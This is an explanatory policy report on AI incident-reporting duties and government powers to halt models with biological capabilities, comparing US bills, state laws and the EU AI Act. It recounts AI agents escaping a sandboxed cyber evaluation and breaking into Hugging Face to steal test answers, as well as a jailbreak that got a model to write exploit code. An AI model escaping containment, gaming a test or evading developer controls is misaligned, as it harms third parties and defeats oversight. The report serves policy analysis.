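# Mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt AI models with biological capabilities

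## What the two powers are and which models they concern

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can help a person understand, design or produce dangerous pathogens and toxins. This biological capability has led lawmakers to consider two powers over the companies that develop such models. Under mandatory incident reporting, a developer must tell a public authority about dangerous events involving a model, and sometimes about dangerous test results. A stop order is a binding government order to withhold, suspend, restrict or withdraw a model. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have held versions of both powers for decades, but the powers are mostly new for AI. California and New York enacted reporting duties for large developers in 2025, and several bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would create one or both powers.

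### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad data and can perform many tasks. They could aid misuse mostly by providing knowledge. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, an August 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how a person without training could use one to search the literature, reason through a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment had failed. The paper emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical know-how (handling a micropipette, for instance) that people normally acquire by working in a laboratory. It also reports that leading language models already outperform human experts on tests of virology knowledge. Those tests do not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other resources they have.

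A biological design model is a specialised model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Two well-known examples are AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models sequences on the scale of whole genomes. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that these models are meant to speed up complex laboratory work or replace slow, expensive trial and error with computation. The models could therefore aid misuse by supplying a better design or a new one, which is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

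The two kinds of model are increasingly used together. Pannu and colleagues describe chatbot interfaces that operate protein and molecular design tools for the user, which could let less experienced people use those tools. Either kind of model can also connect to an automated laboratory.

Much of the proposed law covers only general-purpose models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July to create federal oversight of the most advanced systems, defines a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data, is useful for general purposes, and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. A biological design model would normally fall outside that definition, however capable it was, because its data and purpose are narrow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained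 primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. Pannu and colleagues note that genomic models have since passed that lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

### From a design to a pathogen

Turning a digital design into a working pathogen still takes several physical steps. Someone has to obtain the genetic material, often from a company that makes DNA to order. Producing something living from it takes a laboratory, specialised equipment and trained people. They then have to test the result, because a model's prediction about a biological system is a guess until an experiment confirms it. The Belfer Center paper concludes that these barriers still matter but are weakening. Automation is taking over some of the skilled work, and no binding federal rule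 requires DNA companies to screen all their private orders for dangerous sequences.

This affects how much to expect from either power. A stop order removes one source of help with knowledge or design, but it doesn't restrict access to materials, equipment or skilled staff. That is why the same paper also recommends compulsory screening of DNA orders and licences for sensitive laboratory equipment.

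### What a developer might have to report

An incident is an event that caused harm or breached a safeguard. If an intruder copied the parameters of a model that designs enzymes for washing powder, that would be an incident, although nobody would fall ill. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would be a near miss if an engineer noticed just before release that a new version of a chatbot lacked the filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and restored it.

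A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has misused it. A 2025 experiment described in the Belfer Center paper is a harmless analogue. Scientists designed the genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria, not people) on a computer, synthesised the DNA and introduced it into bacteria. Some of the resulting phages infected *E. coli*. The experiment showed that software could design the genome of a working virus, although nothing had gone wrong and no safeguard had failed.

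Laws can treat these categories very differently. The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" by four triggers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of the model;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

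*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm. Neither the missing chatbot filter nor a capability finding would match any of them. A finding could instead be reported under a separate duty, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which requires large developers to report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including from use inside the company.

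However, the bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the danger is a biological weapon, the model's help must also be of a kind that is not publicly available. A company with a worrying test result would therefore have to make a difficult judgement about the likelihood and scale of harm before it knew whether it had anything to report.

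### The forms a stop order can take

A stop order can restrict a model without switching it off for everyone. The mildest form lets the model stay in service as long as a named safeguard is working. A government can also limit who may use a model (only verified laboratories, for example), what they may use it for, or how they reach it, such as by closing the interface for programmers while leaving the chatbot open. It can also block the public release of a finished model or withdraw one that is already deployed. Withdrawal is more disruptive because people may already depend on the model.

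The government can also order a company to stop training a model or to stop its own staff from running it. An order that blocked only public release would leave the model on the company's servers, where an employee could still misuse it or an intruder could steal it. The FRONTIER Act would authorise the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part, if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

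Such an order works only if the company can carry it out. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency action, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. However, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters.

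A narrow restriction may become a broad one in practice. In June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by taking both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

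### Why lawmakers pair reporting with stopping

The main reason is that a developer knows what its model can do, how people are using it and what has gone wrong, while a regulator knows little of this unless somebody tells it. The Belfer Center paper accepts that developers understand the technology better than government can, and adds that the specialists who could check their work are scarce and often earn far more in industry.

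But a regulator needs this knowledge to justify an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would first issue a provisional order. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported that order. The Secretary would also have to set out in writing the factual basis for any final order. Without reports from the company, the evidence would have to come from whistleblowers, the press or the government's own tests.

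The bill also directly links the two powers. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed outside assessor, which it calls an independent verification organization. If the assessor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who would then consider an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

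Reporting also depends on the power to halt models, though less strictly. If a regulator learned that a deployed model was giving dangerous help with a pathogen but had no authority to intervene, it could only ask the developer to act. The report might still alert other companies or lead legislators to pass a law, and some proposals call for reporting without a stop order. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a separate U.S. House bill, has the stated purpose of making certain developers report to the Commerce Secretary. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a second Harvard study, from the Belfer Center, recommends compulsory biosecurity tests before deployment, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and incident reporting. It proposes that a federal body set the testing standards, and suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced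 models. Its principal recommendations do not include a stop order.

A bill that contains both powers may set a higher threshold for halting a model than for requiring a report. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events. On the commentary's reading, a model's escape from its test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours, while an emergency order would require an imminent catastrophe. This difference is not obviously a flaw, because there are good reasons to ask for information on slight grounds and to use coercion only on strong ones. But it leaves a middle range of cases in which officials know of a problem and cannot use the emergency power to order anyone to fix it.

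### How the link can work against itself

A developer who fears an order to halt its model has a reason not to look for danger, or not to tell anyone about it. The problem is worst for capability findings, which exist only if somebody runs the test. Stolen parameters may turn up elsewhere, and an outbreak will come to light whether or not the company reports it. A company that expects to lose a product over a bad result can run fewer or easier tests, and it breaks no reporting rule by not reporting what it never found.

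Pannu and colleagues found no common industry approach to evaluating biological design models. When they wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. They argue for testing before deployment, while adding safeguards or limiting access can still make a difference. A bad result is also most awkward commercially at that stage.

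Lawmakers can weaken the incentive without removing the link. If the law requires the tests, skipping them is itself a violation. If an outside assessor sees the results, the developer no longer decides alone whether to report them. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach. Its assessors would have access to unredacted records at any time, and the act backs the duty with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

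But the developer would still hire the assessor. The Belfer Center paper, which favours licensed private auditors, warns that evaluators who depend financially on the companies they assess could repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that developers should fund the system but neither choose nor directly pay their evaluators. *Deterrence by Resilience* would add rewards for organisations that submit to independent audits, such as tax credits and protection from liability.

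### The gap in federal law

The Belfer Center paper found that the United States has neither a federal baseline for incident reporting nor a clear power to stop deployment. Federal agencies can partly regulate frontier models under export-control rules, the Defense Production Act and a statute on international economic emergencies, but comprehensive oversight would take new legislation. A new administration can rescind requirements that the previous one imposed under these authorities. The 2023 reporting rule for biological models was based on the Defense Production Act and lasted about fifteen months.

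The paper bases this finding on a legal study that the Institute for Law & AI published in July 2024, almost two years before the government's order to Anthropic. The order does not overturn the finding, but it suggests that the gap is more a lack of clarity than a lack of power, because an authority written for exports was enough to take two models out of service.

There are three positions on how to fill the gap. Supporters of an emergency power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would generally let developers release models and have the government intervene temporarily when danger is imminent. Supporters of approval before release would require developers to show that their models are safe first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the nonprofit published on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before the systems it covers could be used, and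 would ban the most dangerous ones. Opponents of new mandatory powers doubt that the benefits of either approach would justify the drawbacks. The Belfer Center paper cites David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, among the critics who argue that complex regulation keeps new companies out and favours large ones that can afford to comply.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Can anyone measure biological danger well enough to trigger a report or an order? Do those required to report incidents do so, and does anyone learn from the reports? Judging by fields where regulators can already stop a product, what limits keep that power both quick and fair? And which models, and which copies of them, can an order reach?

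## What state and European law already requires

Developers of frontier models already have reporting duties, though none imposed by Congress. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market. The laws differ most on halting a model, since only the AI Act lets officials have one taken off the market. That power became enforceable in August 2026.

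### The three state laws

California acted first when Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had earlier requested an expert report to guide the state's policy. In that report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need a system for learning about harms after models are released. They thought existing regulators could act on some of what incident reports revealed, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. SB 53 is consistent with that advice, since it creates a reporting channel but no power to halt a model.

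On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's duties were in force in early December 2026.

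The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the same computing threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but could not be fined under these laws for failing to. Biological design models would normally fall outside all three laws, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

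Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define identically and more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act would. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied a frontier model with extensive knowledge of virology, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft trigger until somebody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only trigger that requires no harm is a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, and the episode must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

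The definition of catastrophic risk covers, among other things, a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act and also excludes publicly available information. A poisoning that killed ten people with a model's help would arguably not qualify, because the threshold is set for mass casualties.

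The table compares the state laws with the European rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations) |
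| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| **Biological weapons** | Expert-level help is a catastrophic risk if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | The same | The same | One of the systemic risks that signatories of the Code must assess |
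| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
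| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Date of effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
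| **Power to order a stop** | None | None, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | None, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate | Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The 24-hour deadlines are less demanding than they look because they apply only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the report goes to whichever police or public safety authority is appropriate. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, while the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

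New York and Illinois come closest to a stop order by requiring disclosure statements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no safety information. After a hearing, a developer that failed to file would face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The requirement is closer to a business registration than to a licence, and neither law expressly allows officials to shut down a model whose developer has not filed.

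Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the independent audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's safety-framework requirements. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

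### What the European Union requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American states. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Draft guidelines on incident reporting from the European Commission (2025) mainly concern a separate duty, in Article 73, for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants.

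The Act states the duty in general terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other risks. The Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways.

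Deadlines under the Code depend on the kind of harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property or the environment. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a Future of Life Institute survey of company practices.

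The required contents differ even more than the deadlines. A state report needs little beyond the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The Code requires a provider to describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the root cause and the corrective action. Officials could use a Code report to help decide whether to restrict a model, whereas from a state report they would mostly learn that they need to start asking questions.

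A company may worry that such a full account will be used against it. The Commission holds that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this with European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

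### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission would normally begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which its guidance *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as its first tool of choice. If these do not resolve a concern, the AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to the model to evaluate it. A provider that refuses access faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

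The Office may then open a structured dialogue, where the provider can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. If the Commission still considers action necessary, it can request that the provider comply with its obligations, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the power is less strictly limited than this sequence suggests. The structured dialogue is optional. The Commission can request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't include that condition, though the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" still applies. A provider that challenged a recall would probably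 argue that a recall, as the harsher measure, must require at least as much evidence as a request for safeguards.

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a "request" under Article 93. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The request therefore works much like a stop order, although a very rich company could in theory choose to pay the fine instead of complying.

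The article is narrower in scope than the order proposed in the FRONTIER Act. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. A model that only the developer's own staff use is not on the market, so it could not be recalled. The Commission might be able to request safeguards for internal use, but the article does not mention halting training or internal deployment.

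The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks the amendments, shows none in Article 93.

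The recall power was new when the Commission's guidance and Wilson Sonsini's account were published, and neither mentions any use of it. The Commission says it prefers dialogue, which suggests that recalls will be rare and that the power's main effect may be to give developers a reason to cooperate earlier.

### China and other countries

China has required developers to report some incidents since 2023, but its rules are mainly about unlawful content. Under Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI, a provider must promptly remove such content, retrain the model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. A separate regulation on synthetic media imposes a similar duty. The Future of Life Institute describes this as an incident-reporting system for information integrity that is not directly tied to catastrophic events. The interim measures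 also let regulators suspend a provider's service for serious violations. Neither the reporting duty nor the suspension power was designed for biological capabilities.

Most other countries have less in place. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even this figure may be generous, because the assessment measures whether arrangements exist and provides little evidence of how well they work.

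### The break-in of July 2026

A cyberattack in July 2026 tested these laws. It raised the questions of when a developer must tell the government that its safeguards have failed and how much it must disclose. The attack did not involve biology, but a biological near miss would raise the same questions.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happened. OpenAI's researchers were testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. They had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined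 the models to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

The public learned of the attack from its victim. Five days later, it learned who was responsible. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that had taken or how quickly it had warned Hugging Face. They note that many commentators thought the lessons of the event, and how much concern it deserved, depended on missing details.

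California had the only state law in force at the time. Its reporting duty falls on developers, so Hugging Face, as the victim, had no duty to report, although any member of the public may file a report. Most of the triggers clearly did not apply to OpenAI, because nobody had died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining trigger was deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements.

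To qualify, the models must have used deceptive techniques against their developer. They evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deception. But they may also have used every available means to complete the task without trying to hide anything. Public accounts did not show whether they tried to conceal their actions.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

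The hardest element to satisfy is that the episode must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but it also requires a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited financial harm too remote from such an outcome, and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it. A state official could read the definition differently.

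European law may have come closer to covering the event. OpenAI's duties under the AI Act already applied to its newer models on the European market, and the attack resembled what the Code categorizes as a serious cybersecurity breach. But one of the models was unreleased, the attack took place during an internal test, and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. Any report to the AI Office would have been confidential.

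A clear duty to report in California would not necessarily have produced faster disclosure. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 16 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July, ten days after it told the public. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 19 July, two days before the public disclosure. The lack of a clear duty mattered more for content than for timing because OpenAI chose what to disclose, although even a mandatory report would have required only a short description.

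Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes a developer decide whether an episode involved deception and raised catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though officials often need the report and an investigation to answer those questions. They would instead require developers to report information that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or shows a failure of safety or security. This would produce more reports, many of them minor. They accept this because the initial notices could be brief, with fuller reports due once the developer had dealt with the problem.

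The duties in SB 53 add to any that other laws impose, so a developer that does not have to report an incident to the state may still be liable under those laws.

### A dangerous test result with no harm done

Suppose a large developer tests a model that only its staff use and finds that it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. If nobody has misused the model and no safeguard has failed, none of the state laws would require an incident report, because there has been no theft, injury, loss of control or deception. This fits poorly with SB 53's preamble, which says that timely incident reporting helps the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models.

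The state might still learn of the finding later, through a separate requirement. When a large developer in California assesses the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, it must summarise the results for the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The company could also argue that the requirement doesn't cover a finding about what the public might do with the model after release, because that finding doesn't concern internal use.

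If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release, with redactions where public safety requires them. Officials might therefore read about the danger on the day the public gains access to the model. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish the summary. An employee who works on these risks could warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and SB 53 prohibits the company from retaliating if the employee reasonably believes that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

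New York's law would initially lead to much the same result, but it is easier to extend. The new office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, which might allow it to require reports of dangerous test results without a new statute. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to examine unredacted versions of a developer's published safety documents, but the state's copy of the audit report may be redacted.

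The states also differ in what officials could do with the information. New York's office may pass summaries of internal risk assessments to other government bodies, which would include CAISI. The equivalent provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because the federal government is usually better placed to assess a threat to national security. A summary of a biological finding could end up with a state emergency agency that cannot halt the model and has no clear authority to alert anyone who can.

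European law does not treat the finding as a serious incident either, but it gives the regulator information about the model earlier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code requires a full risk-management process before major decisions such as releasing a new model. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards when they place it on the market. If that report caused concern, the Office could evaluate the model, and the Commission could request new safeguards or restrict the model's availability. The AI Act is the only one of the four laws under which a test result alone could lead officials to keep a model from the public.

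Some developers have made voluntary promises that go further than the state laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which includes company reports up to October 2025, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The survey found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Companies can change these promises at any time, and the promises alone give regulators no power to fine them for doing so.

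### Published records of reports

None of the three states has yet had to publish a count of the reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and New York must do so from 1 January 2028. Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

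California's first figure will be hard to interpret. Few companies train models above the threshold, and nearly every trigger requires injury or worse, so the number could easily be zero. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report, or that events like the July break-in fell outside the definition.

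## Stopping a model without a dedicated law: the June 2026 export order

The government based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on an export law, one of three older statutes that officials might use against an AI model. Congress wrote these statutes to control exports, respond to foreign threats and direct industrial production. The general public regained access nearly three weeks after the order.

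### Three laws with other purposes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad. The item may be a physical product, software or "technology", which the U.S. Code (2021) defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in Ohio releases controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats the release as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export.

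The department usually sets its controls in public regulations, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

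A letter can block transfers until BIS grants a licence, which can include conditions. But BIS cannot use a letter to directly order a company to stop training a model, withhold it from American citizens in the United States, or report its test results.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can use the act to block or regulate transactions in which foreign persons have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, which suggests that IEEPA could reach remote use of a model. But it would not reach a purely domestic sale, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury office that runs the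 sanctions also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis than export law for an order like the one in June.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President make companies fill government orders before other customers' and lets officials collect information about industry. President Biden used the second power in Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that set the reporting threshold for biological models. The order also covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for the parameters, and their safety test results, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or acquire.

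That duty came closer to compulsory reporting of capability findings than the incident rules in any of the three state laws. But the order gave officials no power to stop a model with alarming results. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order four months later. The act did not change, so a later President could impose a similar duty for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The act is a less natural basis for a stop order because it is meant to get things made, though a President might try to use its power to allocate scarce resources to divert computing capacity from a training run.

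### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked potentially dangerous requests. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*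 (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

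At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to give any foreign national access to it, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

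Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not require it, because the restriction applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, since the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French tourist in Chicago. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. If a hospital had built Fable 5 into its scheduling system, Anthropic might have been able to identify the hospital but not the nationality of the nurse using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the restriction could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model automatically. Reddie suggests in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose,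 but the risk of criminal penalties already gave the company good reason not to guess users' nationality.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

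Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using a model, because it could name every organisation with access to Mythos 5 but not every user of Fable 5, which was for the general public.

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

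In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards, and notify them of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. These promises followed the stop order, although Congress had required neither the order nor the reporting. They apply only to Anthropic, carry no stated penalty, and let the company judge which jailbreaks are significant.

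### The dispute over the facts

Lutnick said the reason for the order was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

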